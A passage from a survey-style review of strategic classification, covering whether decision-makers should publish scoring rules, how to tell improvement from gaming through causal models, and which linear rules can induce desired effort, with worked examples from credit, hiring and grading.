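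The applicants and their connections were real, but their responses were simulated by a model that assumes each person fully trusts their estimate. Someone unsure of the cut-off might aim a few points higher to be safe, which would avoid many of the worst failures. The data also defined correct decisions by Prosper's credit grades, not by who repaid.

Another limit is that the bank hides a rule it designed for publication. Ghalme and colleagues call such a bank optimistic because it assumes that people's estimates of the rule will be close enough. If the school knew that everyone believed the cut-off was 79, it could secretly accept scores of 79 and make ten mistakes instead of 200. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker who knows how people will respond to each hidden rule can learn a good hidden rule from data. They regard that knowledge as unrealistic, and a decision-maker who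 publishes the rule doesn't need it.

### Publishing as a promise

Publishing can also help a decision-maker by committing it to a rule it would otherwise be tempted to change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to estimate a person's natural level, η, which is what their data would show without any manipulation. People also differ in gaming ability, γ. The decision-maker sees a figure x and makes the decision βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the data. People respond by presenting

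x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The more weight the decision-maker puts on x, the more x reflects gaming ability instead of the natural level.

If m is 1 and η and γ are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, the decision-maker's squared error has two parts. One arises because manipulation makes the data less informative, and the other because the decision-maker departs from the best prediction those data allow.

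| Weight on the data | Error from manipulated data | Error from departing from the best prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A weight of 1 is right for data that nobody has manipulated, but once people respond to it, the decision-maker does no better than if it gave everyone the average decision. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the weight as behaviour changes, the weight can settle at 0.68, which best predicts η given the behaviour it produces. A weight of 0.59 does better because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68, where it already predicts best, barely worsens prediction, and the reduction in manipulation more than makes up for that loss.

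Keeping to 0.59 is difficult because people manipulate the data less under that weight, and once the data arrive, the weight that best predicts η is 0.74. A decision-maker free to change the weight would therefore raise it. If people expect that, they manipulate more from the start, and the advantage disappears. The result therefore requires commitment, and secrecy can make predictions worse even if people reason perfectly. Nobody can check a promise about a hidden rule, so people have reason to expect 0.68, the weight the decision-maker would still want to use once the data arrive.

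Publishing the rule works only if the decision-maker sticks to it, and competition makes that harder. According to Frankel and Kartik, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to rivals that use the data fully, so a market with many banks will tend towards a weight of 0.68. A regulator could hold all the banks to a lower weight.

Lowering the weight helps because people differ in gaming ability. If everyone manipulated by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract that amount, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, and would have no reason to lower the weight. When gaming ability and natural level are unrelated, greater differences in gaming ability require a larger reduction, but the best weight is always at least about 79% of the weight reached by repeated re-estimation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in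 which disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% and that of a rule adjusted for manipulation by about 8%. This also suggests that it helps to allow for manipulation in advance.

The advice to use a lower weight can reverse if the response itself has value. A school may want students to study for its exam, or an employer may want more output during a trial project, which would be a reason to put more weight on the result even if that made it a less accurate measure of talent. The advice can also reverse if the decision-maker cares about γ directly, for example because people who are good at preparing for tests also do well later. In the example above, a decision-maker who gives γ more than about 38% of the importance, and η the rest, should use a higher weight than repeated re-estimation would reach.

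### Hiding the data from the lender

A credit bureau can provide part of this benefit to a lender that cannot commit to a rule. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to several features and adds an intermediary, such as the company behind the FICO score. The intermediary sees a borrower's features, combines them into one score using a rule it has committed to, and gives the lender only the score. The lender then makes the best decision it can given that score.

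A bureau's score can put too little weight on features that some borrowers manipulate much more than others, as long as the lender sees only the total. A lender who saw every feature would undo this by giving each one the weight that predicts best. The score also has to put too much weight on other features, because the lender would scale up a score that was too cautious overall. Borrowers know the scoring rule in this case, and the secrecy that helps is the bureau hiding their individual features from the lender.

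In Ball's model, a lender's decisions are least accurate when it sees all the features and cannot commit to a decision rule, usually more accurate when it sees only the score, and most accurate when it can commit to its own rule. In his example with two features, manipulation of the second varies twice as much between people as manipulation of the first. The squared errors under the three arrangements are about 0.377, 0.376 and 0.375, compared with 0.333 if nobody manipulated anything. The improvement from commitment is tiny here, but it was larger in the example with one feature, where the error fell from 0.32 to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when people with lower natural levels are much better at gaming. A particular lender would need data to estimate its own gain.

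In the case where Ball compares the features one by one, commitment also helps borrowers on average. Each feature gets less weight when the lender can commit than when it relies on the score, so borrowers manipulate less while the average decision stays the same. Those who are best at manipulation may still prefer the score.

### Deliberate vagueness

A decision-maker can also announce that part of the rule is random. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study this idea for a job with two tasks, where only the employee knows which task is easier for them. A fixed reward for each task gives the employee a reason to concentrate on the easier one. Neglecting either task becomes risky when the employee doesn't know how much each will count.

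Suppose a student has ten hours to study two topics, and her teacher wants her to balance her effort between them. An hour earns 1.2 marks on topic A or 1 mark on topic B. The student values a final mark at its square root, which means that she dislikes risk. If the teacher announces that the final mark will be the average for the two topics, the student spends all ten hours on A. If the teacher announces that a coin toss will decide which topic counts, she spends about five and a half hours on A and four and a half on B. The uncertainty balances her effort but leaves her worse off, with an expected value of 2.35 instead of 2.45, because her mark now depends partly on luck.

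A student who didn't mind risk would still spend all ten hours on A. Ball's borrowers don't mind risk either, and he finds that adding randomness to the best linear score only makes decisions less accurate. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that vagueness is most likely to beat a transparent scheme when people dislike risk, they only slightly prefer one task to the other, and the employer needs effort on both because each makes the other more valuable. Their employer benefits from hiding how much each task will count, but the employee still has to know which tasks matter.

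### When publication helps a firm

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) finds a broad set of conditions, in a model of hiring, under which a firm gains by publishing its rule. Firms often defend secrecy by saying that gaming would ruin their predictions, and the paper examines that claim. Its argument depends on the difference between features that make someone a better worker and features that only correlate with good work.

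Suppose a firm has 100 applicants, half of them able. An able worker earns the firm 10 and any other worker loses it 10. Forty of the able applicants and ten of the others belong to a certain club. If the firm secretly hires club members, it earns 400 − 100 = 300. If it publishes everything it looks at, everyone joins the club and the firm can no longer learn anything from membership. Able applicants then need another way to stand out, such as a training course that adds 2 to what any worker earns the firm. The job is worth 1 to an applicant, and the course costs an able applicant 0.4 and anyone else 1.2. If the firm hires those who complete the course, only the 50 able applicants take it, and the firm earns 50 × 12 = 600.

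This result depends on the course costing some applicants more than others. If it cost everyone 0.4, all 100 applicants would take it, and the firm would earn 600 − 400 = 200 by hiring them, less than it earned from the secret rule. Publication would be even worse if the course were cheap for everyone and added nothing to their work.

Publishing the rule can hurt applicants even when it helps the firm. In the example, the firm hires 50 people either way, but under the published rule each of them pays for the course, so the applicants' total gain falls from 50 to 30. Ten able people who were not in the club gain jobs, while ten less able members lose theirs. Wang and colleagues likewise find that publishing does not always leave users better off. They also find that it can make the firm's predictions more accurate, and that the firm can gain even when the hidden rule relied mostly on features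 like club membership that people can change at almost no cost. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four authors worked, notes that the model leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

### What decides the matter

If every response is gaming, whether secrecy works better depends largely on what people would believe about the hidden rule. Ball suggests that secrecy may improve accuracy if it lowers everyone's expected return from manipulation equally, but may reduce accuracy if it gives people different beliefs. In the example from Hennessy and Goodhart's model, everyone responded to a published weight of 2 by adding 4 points, which the lender subtracted. Suppose instead that the lender hides the weight and everyone guesses 1. They raise their scores by only 2 points, at a cost of 0.5 instead of 2, and a lender who knows this can still correct for it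 exactly. But if half guess 0 and half guess 2, the scores rise by 0 or 4 points. The lender can subtract only the average of 2, so it misjudges everyone by 2 points.

Secrecy works best when people have few past decisions to learn from and no group knows much more about the rule than another. These conditions are more likely for a new rule, or one that decides few cases, than for a national credit score, where people can learn from years of decisions and plenty of published advice. Wrong guesses about a secret rule do the most harm when it has a sharp cut-off and many qualified people are just below it.

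The case for publishing the rule is stronger when the decision-maker can keep to it and when the changes people make raise their qualifications. The second condition matters more if the decision-maker wants people to improve. People may improve for their own reasons under a secret rule, but the rule can direct their effort only if they have some idea of what it rewards.

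## How can improvement be told apart from gaming?

A decision-maker who wants a published rule to raise applicants' qualifications has to know which changes raise them, and records of past applicants usually aren't enough to determine this. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that filters job applicants partly by the code they have written for free public (open-source) projects. Contributors tend to be better engineers, but this may be because contributing improved their skills or because better engineers are more likely to contribute.

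Suppose a company has 200 applicants. Of the 100 who contribute, 70 are skilled, and of the 100 who don't, 30 are. The company announces that it will interview only contributors, and everyone starts contributing. If contributing builds skill, and nothing else links the two, 70% of all applicants end up skilled, or 140 instead of 100. If skill leads people to contribute, there are still 100 skilled applicants, and contributing no longer helps the company identify them. The company's records from before the announcement are the same in both cases.

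### Arrows and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrow runs from contributions to skill if contributing builds skill, and from skill to contributions if skilled people choose to contribute. Each variable also has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from unrecorded influences such as talent or luck.

Miller and colleagues assume that the arrows never form a loop and that the unrecorded influences on different variables are independent. Both assumptions can fail. Contributing may build skill that leads to more contributing, which is a loop unless the graph treats each year separately. Free time may increase both contributing and skill, in which case the graph needs to include it as a separate variable.

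An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. Its effects follow the arrows of the causal graph, only from cause to effect. If skill causes contributions, making everyone contribute replaces the equation that determined contributions but does not change skill.

Miller and colleagues treat a person's response to a rule as an intervention on the features she changes. They ask what y would have been if her features had been x′, given that they were originally x. The original features matter because they carry information about her unrecorded qualities, which stay the same when she responds. If talent leads people to contribute, someone who starts contributing because of the company's announcement does not gain the talent that led others to contribute unprompted.

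Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that P(y=1|x) stays fixed when people change their features. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) find that this holds if the rule uses only features that cause y and those features are independent of the unrecorded causes of y.

### Measuring improvement

The improvement that a rule f brings about is

I(f) = E[y after people respond to f] − E[y before they respond],

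where E is the average over the whole population. In the hiring example, I(f) is 140/200 − 100/200 = 0.2 if contributing builds skill, and 0 if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and that it otherwise encourages gaming.

I(f) is an average, so it can be positive even if some people become less qualified. Miller and colleagues therefore also define it separately for each group of people who start with the same features.

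Whether a change counts as improvement or gaming depends on how the decision-maker defines y. In the school example, if extra points reflect real learning, a cut-off of 80 raises the scores only of applicants who were already qualified. I(f) is therefore zero, and the change counts as gaming even though 200 people learned something. If the school instead defined y as the score itself, I(f) for the same rule would be about 2.1 points.

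### Rewarding an effect instead of a cause

A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses a non-causal feature, one whose change doesn't itself alter the qualification, because people can sometimes raise that feature by doing something useful. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that estimates people's health partly from the steps counted by a Fitbit wristband. The recorded number of steps doesn't itself affect health, but a person can raise it by exercising, which improves health, or by putting the Fitbit on the dog. Whether rewarding steps improves health depends largely on which method people find easier.

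Miller and colleagues make the point with a numerical example, which fits the software company if x is practice, y is skill and z is contributions. Practice raises skill, and skill raises contributions:

y = x + noise, z = y + noise.

The company rewards only z, at one unit of benefit per unit of contributions. An applicant who changes practice by a and contributions by b pays

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²).

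C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how quickly the cost rises when each feature is changed alone, and C₁₂ determines how changing one affects the cost of changing the other. When C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, as Miller and colleagues assume, the best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁.

If C₁₁ = 1.25, C₁₂ = −0.5 and C₂₂ = 1, applicants raise practice by 0.5 and contributions by 1.25, at a cost of 0.625, and are better off by 0.625. If they ignored practice, they would raise contributions by 1 and be better off by only 0.5. The company doesn't reward practice, but applicants still practice because it makes contributing easier. Economists call activities that make each other easier complementary. Skill rises by 0.5, so I(f) = 0.5.

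If C₁₂ is instead +0.5, practising and contributing get in each other's way, perhaps because both take up the same evenings. Applicants still raise contributions by 1.25, but they cut practice by 0.5 and their skill falls by 0.5. The company's rule, causal graph and past data are the same as before, so they aren't enough to predict whether the rule will do good or harm. The company also needs to know how doing more of one activity changes the effort the other takes.

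### Finding a good rule means finding causes

Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding rules with I(f) above zero could also discover causes. The procedure would take data on a population and a cost function, and either return such a rule or correctly report that none exists. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked, but not which caused which, could find the direction of every link by calling the procedure once per link.

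To find the direction of the arrow between two variables A and B, the proof sets up an artificial design problem.

1. Treat B as the qualification and A as one of the features.
2. Make A free to change, and make every other change cost more than any reward could repay.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that raises B.

If the arrow runs from B to A, changing A cannot affect B, because any indirect route from A to B would complete a loop and the graph has none. No rule can then raise B, so the procedure must report failure. If the arrow runs from A to B, some rule raises B, and the procedure must return such a rule. The procedure's output therefore shows which way the arrow runs.

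The proof still has to show that such a rule exists when A causes B. The best value of A may differ between people and depend on their original features, including A itself, which they will have changed by the time the rule is applied. So the proof adds a copy of A that is too hard to change and therefore preserves the original value. The rule calculates each person's target from the copy and the other features, and rewards people whose A matches the target. Reaching the target takes no effort, so everyone does. The argument also works if people's responses are only approximately optimal.

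The direction of a causal arrow generally can't be determined from past data alone. In the hiring example, the data and the costs can be the same whether or not contributing builds skill, but a rule that encourages improvement exists only if it does. A procedure that receives only the data and the costs must therefore give a wrong answer in one of the two cases. The company needs more information, which could come from an experiment, knowledge of how engineers learn, or a method that infers causes from the way people respond to its rules.

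The theorem assumes that whenever A causes B, there is some way of setting A, possibly different for different people, that raises B on average. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds in a large class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if y = εx, where ε averages zero and is independent of x. For example, a larger stake on a fair coin toss makes the wins and losses larger, but the average winnings stay at zero. The procedure would report failure, and the test would wrongly indicate that the arrow runs from winnings to stake. If the assumption holds for only some of the links, a modified version of the theorem covers those.

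### The knowledge inside a cost function

Miller and colleagues prove a parallel result for outcome-monotonic costs, under which a change has a positive cost only if it raises the qualification. A procedure that could always construct such a cost function from data could also find the direction of every causal arrow, again with one call per link. For each linked pair A and B, the proof treats B as the outcome and allows people to change only A. If A causes B, at least one change has a positive cost. If B causes A, every change has zero cost because changing A cannot raise B.

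A single cost function of this kind can contain a lot of causal information. Suppose that a borrower's qualification is a weighted sum of the features that cause it, plus noise, and that a bank knows the outcome-monotonic cost of raising or lowering each feature by one unit. If raising savings has a cost and lowering them is free, savings help people repay. If lowering debt has a cost and raising it is free, debt makes repayment less likely. If opening and closing a credit card are both free, the number of cards has no effect on repayment. With ten features, 20 costs are enough to show whether each feature helps, hurts or has no effect, so a bank that could write down those costs would already know which features to reward.

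### What the theorems leave open

Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure able to solve every problem of this kind would have to capture causal knowledge, whether or not its designers described it that way. They write that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", meaning that the theorems do not show that causes are impossible to learn or take too much computing time to work out.

They also don't rule out success in a particular case. A company that correctly guesses that a training course builds skill can reward people for taking it without drawing a causal graph. The company only has to be right about the direction of one causal link, while the procedure in the theorem has to work for any pair of linked variables.

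Many models assume the causal knowledge they need. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the teacher knows that studying helps students and cheating doesn't. Horowitz and Rosenfeld assume that the decision-maker can tell which features cause y and which only correlate with it. They add that causes matter even to a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy, because any change in y, for better or worse, can make its predictions less accurate.

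*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* objects that decision-makers often lack the knowledge needed to sort features in advance. Its model doesn't require sorting and allows both manipulation and improvement, and the published rule affects where manipulation occurs. But, like sorting, the model requires a causal assumption, in this case about how a change in features affects a person's chance of being qualified.

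### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming much as Miller and colleagues do, but add that it must be deliberate. They use the word neutrally and say that the motives of people who game range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". By their definition, nearly everyone games. For example, students take crash courses for college entrance tests, and sober drivers avoid main roads on New Year's Eve to escape police checkpoints. They consider it reasonable to assume, though they give no data, that people are more likely to call gaming cheating when low-status people do it and shrewd when high-status people do it.

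Other definitions depend on what the system's owner wanted. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming as an attempt to get a better outcome than the system was designed to give. They note that some companies sell help with gaming. FICO, for example, charges people for information on how their data affect their credit scores. But a customer who uses that information to pay off a debt may well be improving in the causal sense.

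The sociologist Malte Ziewitz studied consultants in Britain who help websites rise in search results. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises his argument that these consultants work in a grey area between good and bad conduct, which the idea of "gaming the system" oversimplifies. Kozlowska's example is the retailer JC Penney, which had irrelevant pages link to its website to raise its position on Google. Google, which had its own interest in the outcome, lowered the site's ranking when it found out. Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* describes research on social media by Petre and her co-authors, who argue that platforms' rules on manipulation reflect their commercial interests more than any consistent idea of deception.

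In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) object that technical definitions of gaming concentrate on harm to the classifier and overlook what people gain from having some control over it. They collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and analysed 718, of which about 17% involved attempts to control the algorithm. One user, who believed that Twitter was suspending accounts for the word "kill" even in jokes, suggested writing "kale" instead. Another complained that people were reporting violent words in role-play to get accounts suspended. Burrell and colleagues don't treat the tweets as representative of Twitter users, but the examples show that control can serve very different purposes.

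Writing "kale" is gaming under the causal definition because it changes the filter's decision without making the message less threatening. But if the message was a harmless joke, the new decision corrects a mistake. Gaming can therefore make a decision more accurate, and calling something gaming doesn't settle whether the decision-maker should try to stop it.

It can also be unclear whose aim y should represent. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, imagine a law firm that favours applicants who play golf because it wants people from privileged backgrounds. A capable graduate from a poorer family takes golf lessons and gets the job. The lessons change neither her legal ability nor her background, so they count as gaming whether y measures ability or background. However, they help the firm make the right decision if y is legal ability, and lead it to the wrong one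 if y is a privileged background. Laufer and colleagues argue that the lessons may be an acceptable way to resist an unjust test, and that the firm's aims deserve as much scrutiny as the applicant's conduct.

In January 2026, van den Boom's *The right to game AI-systems* proposed a right to game automated systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. Part of the disagreement is about what "gaming" means, because this right would include learning how a system works and adjusting one's behaviour to it. A driver who learns that her insurer records harsh braking and starts to drive more carefully is not gaming in the causal sense. The proposal conflicts with the decision-maker's interest in accuracy only where people change the measurement without changing the risk.

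The causal definition also treats y as the quality that matters, but in practice y is often another measurement. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that banks commonly measure credit risk by whether a borrower pays late or defaults within a fixed period. A borrower who takes out a second loan to keep up payments until that period ends has raised y. This counts as an improvement under the definition, even if she is now more likely to default later.

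## Which kinds of effort can a published rule bring about?

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, the teacher sees marks but not effort. Their model shows when a rule based only on marks can make studying the student's best choice. Much of the later research on hidden effort extends their model.

### From effort to marks

In the model, a person has a budget B of effort, such as ten hours a week, to divide among several actions. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the amounts spent on each action, and each unit of action j contributes αⱼᵢ to feature i, the value of that feature is

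xᵢ = gᵢ(α₁ᵢe₁ + α₂ᵢe₂ + …).

The function gᵢ always rises but never gets steeper, which allows for diminishing returns. For example, raising a mark from 90 to 100 may take more work than raising it from 50 to 60.

The decision-maker publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person picks the effort profile with the highest score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that higher features never lower the score and that there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. People therefore use their whole effort budget. If each unit of effort instead carried a fixed penalty, they would behave as they would under some fixed budget.

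In the classroom example, a unit of effort spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark, a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit spent studying adds 2 to both. Suppose returns are constant, and the test has weight β in the final grade and the homework has weight 1 − β. A unit of cheating then adds 3β to the grade, copying adds 3(1 − β), and studying adds 2. Studying is best as long as neither mark carries more than two thirds of the weight. If the test counts for 70%, cheating adds 2.1, which is more than studying adds, so the student cheats instead of studying.

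Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but studying is the better choice when the weights are balanced because it raises both marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that the same idea could help a review site such as Yelp. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but improving the restaurant raises both its rating and its number of visitors.

Balanced weights don't always make students study. If studying added only 1 to each mark, a student could replace an hour of it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. She would get the same marks and have 20 minutes left to raise them further. She can do this under any monotone rule, so no such rule can make her study.

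Diminishing returns change the weights the teacher needs. Suppose studying again adds 2 to both marks, but once a student has spent all her time studying, further work of any kind raises the test mark only half as fast as the homework mark. Each point of weight on the test then gives her half as much reason to work on it. To keep her studying, the teacher must give the test between half and four fifths of the grade, instead of between a third and two thirds.

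### When other actions can replace studying

The substitutability of an action, written κ, is the least effort that could replace one unit of the action without lowering any feature. For action j, it is the solution of a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise y₁ + y₂ + …

subject to α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, with no y below zero.

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each action in the replacement. An action can always replace itself, so κ is at most 1. When studying adds 1 to each mark, κ is 2/3, as in the example with 20 minutes left over. When studying adds 2 to each mark, replacing one unit of it with cheating and copying takes 4/3 units. No replacement takes less than one unit in total, so κ is 1.

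Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some monotone rule can induce an action exactly when κ = 1. If κ is below 1, the person can replace the action with a less demanding alternative and use the effort saved to raise their score. If κ is 1, they use linear programming duality to show that a suitable rule exists. Every linear minimisation problem has a matching maximisation problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here, the dual is to choose feature weights that maximise the action's score per unit of effort, with no action scoring more than 1 per unit.

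κ is also the most that a unit of effort on an action can add to the score when the weights let no action add more than 1 per unit. When studying adds 2 to each mark, a weight of 1/4 on each mark means that studying adds 1 to the score and cheating or copying adds 3/4. When studying adds only 1 to each mark, the best weights are 1/3 each, and studying adds 2/3 to the score while cheating and copying each add 1. When an action's κ equals 1, no other action adds more to the score under the weights that solve the dual, so the action is a best choice under a rule with those weights.

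Diminishing returns do not affect this calculation because they multiply both sides of each feature's constraint by the same factor, so whether a rule can induce studying depends only on the rates α. The size of the budget and the shape of the returns affect only the weights.

The result extends to mixtures of actions. If any monotone rule can induce an effort profile, a linear rule can too, so a teacher who wants a particular mixture gains nothing from more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for doing well on everything. An algorithm can find the linear rule's weights in polynomial time or show that none exist. Whether a rule can induce a mixture depends only on which actions the mixture contains, not on how much effort goes into each.

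The theorem guarantees only that the profile is among the person's best choices, so the person may be indifferent between it and a worse one. It also assumes that people want the highest score they can get. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work best when people are simply accepted or rejected, as with many loans.

### Choosing the best mixture

Suppose a music school wants students to practise their instruments, which adds 3 points per hour to their performance mark, and to study theory, which adds 3 points per hour to their theory mark. Drilling past exam papers adds 2 points per hour to each mark but teaches them little. The rates are the same as in the classroom example, but here the school doesn't want the action that raises both marks.

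Students practise if only the performance mark counts, and study theory if only the theory mark counts. No monotone rule makes them do both, because 45 minutes of drilling can replace half an hour of practice plus half an hour of theory. Averaging the two rules gives the marks equal weight, so an hour of drilling earns 2 points, while an hour of practice or theory earns 1.5. The average of two good rules can therefore be a bad rule, which makes it hard to search for the best one.

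Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a decision-maker who lists the acceptable actions and has a concave objective, which can express a preference for variety. If some rule can induce all the acceptable actions together, then a linear rule can induce any mixture of them, so the decision-maker can find the best mixture in polynomial time. The problem is also tractable when the list is short enough for a computer to check every combination of actions.

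In general, the problem is NP-hard. The proof takes a network of points and lines and turns each point into an acceptable action. Each line becomes an unwanted action that can replace the two actions it joins, as drilling replaced practice and theory. Finding the largest number of acceptable actions that a rule can induce together is then the same as finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, a well-known hard problem. A decision-maker who only wants people to avoid unacceptable actions needs to find just one acceptable action with κ = 1.

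A decision-maker may also want the rule to predict well. If there is only one action to encourage, the linear rules that induce it form a convex set, so the average of any two also induces it. Standard methods can then find the rule in this set that best fits past data. With several acceptable actions, finding that rule can be NP-hard.

### Different people under one rule

These results assume that everyone turns effort into features at the same rates. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, study what happens when people differ but must all face the same rule, as fairness often requires. In their example, a unit of studying adds 4 to Ann's test mark and p to her homework mark, while cheating adds 9 to her homework mark only. For Ben the two marks are the other way round, so studying adds p to his test mark and 4 to his homework mark, and cheating adds 9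 to his test mark. (The names are added here.)

If p is 6, adding up the two marks encourages students to study rather than cheat, because a unit of studying earns each student 10 points and a unit of cheating earns 9.

If p is 4, no linear rule gets both students to study. Ann studies only if the test has at least 1.25 times the weight of the homework, and Ben only if the homework has at least 1.25 times the weight of the test. However, the teacher can set the grade equal to the lower of the two marks. Cheating doesn't raise either student's lower mark, so both study.

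If p is 1, no monotone rule can keep both Ann and Ben studying. Ann can get 4 on the test and 1 on the homework by studying, or 2 and 5 by spending half her effort on cheating. To keep her studying, the rule has to score 4 and 1 at least as high as 2 and 5. It also has to score 2 and 5 higher than 1 and 4, because both marks are higher, so 4 and 1 must score higher than 1 and 4. But Ben gets 1 and 4 by studying, and by the same argument, the rule can keep him studying only if 1 and 4 scores higher than 4 and 1. With a separate rule for each student, the teacher could grade Ann on the test and Ben on the homework.

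In Alon and colleagues' model, one person can imitate another if she can use unwanted actions to match or beat him on every feature he gets from acceptable effort. Her own acceptable effort then has to earn at least as high a score as his, or she will imitate him. They draw an arrow from each person to everyone she can imitate. A monotone rule can get everyone to choose acceptable effort exactly when each person can be assigned an acceptable profile so that no loop of arrows includes someone who can beat the next person on every feature. With p at 1, Ann and Ben form such a loop.

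For any number of people, Alon and colleagues construct a case where a nonlinear rule gets everyone to choose the acceptable action, but no linear rule gets more than one person to do so. They also show that linear rules can be computationally easier to search for.

| Aim | Best monotone rule | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one given effort profile | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
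| Everyone uses only acceptable actions | Polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, otherwise NP-hard | Polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, otherwise NP-hard |
| As many people as possible do either of these | NP-hard even with two features | Polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, otherwise NP-hard |

### Effort that carries over

A series of tests can make studying worthwhile when a single test would not. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the classroom model to several rounds. The teacher announces the weights for every round at the start, and the student maximises the sum of her scores. What she learns in one round helps her in later ones.

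Take the case where studying adds only 1 to each mark and no single test can make the student study. Suppose a unit of studying also adds 0.2 to each mark in every later round, and that cheating and copying add nothing later. With equal weights, cheating earns 1.5 at once, while studying earns 1 at once and 0.2 in each later round. The student prefers to study as long as at least three rounds remain after the current one. In a course with 15 rounds, she studies for the first 12 and cheats in the last three.

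Harris and colleagues conclude that a long enough course can induce the desired kind of effort for as many early rounds as the teacher likes, if that effort accumulates faster than the other kinds. They also prove that linear rules remain sufficient. But a longer course can do harm if the unwanted effort accumulates faster, for example when a student collects old test papers. The result also requires students to plan ahead, since a student who cared only about the next mark would cheat in every round.

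When returns are constant, Harris and colleagues offer a polynomial-time method for finding the best sequence of weights. Its proof relies on the claim that if rules can induce each of two effort plans, some rule can also induce their average. This is false in general. With one round, the model is the same as Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and the music school can induce practice or theory but not an even mixture of them. The method's guarantee therefore needs some further condition. The theorem on linear rules has a separate proof that doesn't depend on the claim.

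### Actions the decision-maker has not thought of

A teacher may know that students can study or copy, but not know every other way they could get marks. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, assume that the decision-maker knows only some of the available actions. They judge each rule by its worst result across all the other actions people might have, and prove that some linear rule always has the best worst-case result.

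An example in an early version of the paper shows why linear rules do well. Suppose studying gives a student an 80% chance of passing an exam and an 80% chance of passing the homework, while copying gives him the same chance on the homework but doesn't help on the exam. Effort is almost no burden to him, and the teacher cares only about the exam.

If the teacher gives one point to any student who passes the homework, the exam or both, studying is the better of the two actions she knows about, because it gives the student two chances to earn the point. But if he can pay someone to write perfect homework, he is sure of the point and can ignore the exam, so the rule guarantees nothing about his exam performance.

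If the teacher instead gives one point for each pass, studying earns 1.6 points on average, so the student will switch to another action only if it earns at least as much. The homework can supply at most 1 of those points, so the student still has at least a 60% chance of passing the exam. Giving a point for the exam alone, which is also a linear rule, raises this guaranteed minimum to 80%.

This is compatible with Alon and colleagues' finding that nonlinear rules can do better, because Tang and colleagues consider only one kind of individual and leave mixed groups to future work. Their guarantee covers only the decision-maker's benefit, which depends only on the final features, so a student who smuggles answers into the exam counts as a success. A linear rule protects the teacher's pass rate against unknown actions, but it doesn't ensure that students study.

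The guarantee is also conservative, because it allows for hidden actions that cost nothing. Tang and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the decision-maker knows a minimum cost, and they suggest that weighting hidden actions by their likelihood might be less pessimistic. Finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general, but if there are finitely many possible sets of features, it is tractable whenever the same problem without hidden actions is tractable.

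### Rewarding one feature to change another

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies people who look for the easiest way to reach a cut-off when changing one feature also changes others, as in a causal graph. The decision-maker wants them to work on some features and not on others. This differs from separating improvement from gaming, because unwanted effort can also bring real improvement. For example, medicine that lowers cholesterol can reduce the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may still prefer the patient to eat better.

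Efthymiou and colleagues calculate how much a unit of effort on a feature changes the score. They multiply the strengths of the links along each path from that feature through the causal graph, then add up the effects on the score. In their case study on heart disease, one rule uses only obesity. A unit of effort on obesity itself raises the score by 1, compared with 0.86 for diet, 0.82 for exercise, 0.64 for drinking less and 0 for smoking less.

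With the same rule and causal links, what people do depends on how the difficulties of changing different features combine. If the difficulties add up and every feature is equally hard to change, people put all their effort into treating obesity directly, for instance with medicine. If the total difficulty is instead the straight-line length of the whole change, spreading effort over several features is easier. People then divide their effort in proportion to the four contributions, and about 70% goes into diet, exercise and drinking less.

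If the decision-maker wants to encourage only one feature, the suitable rules form a convex set for a range of cost functions, including both of these. If it wants to encourage more than one, the set generally isn't convex, so the best rule is hard to find, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

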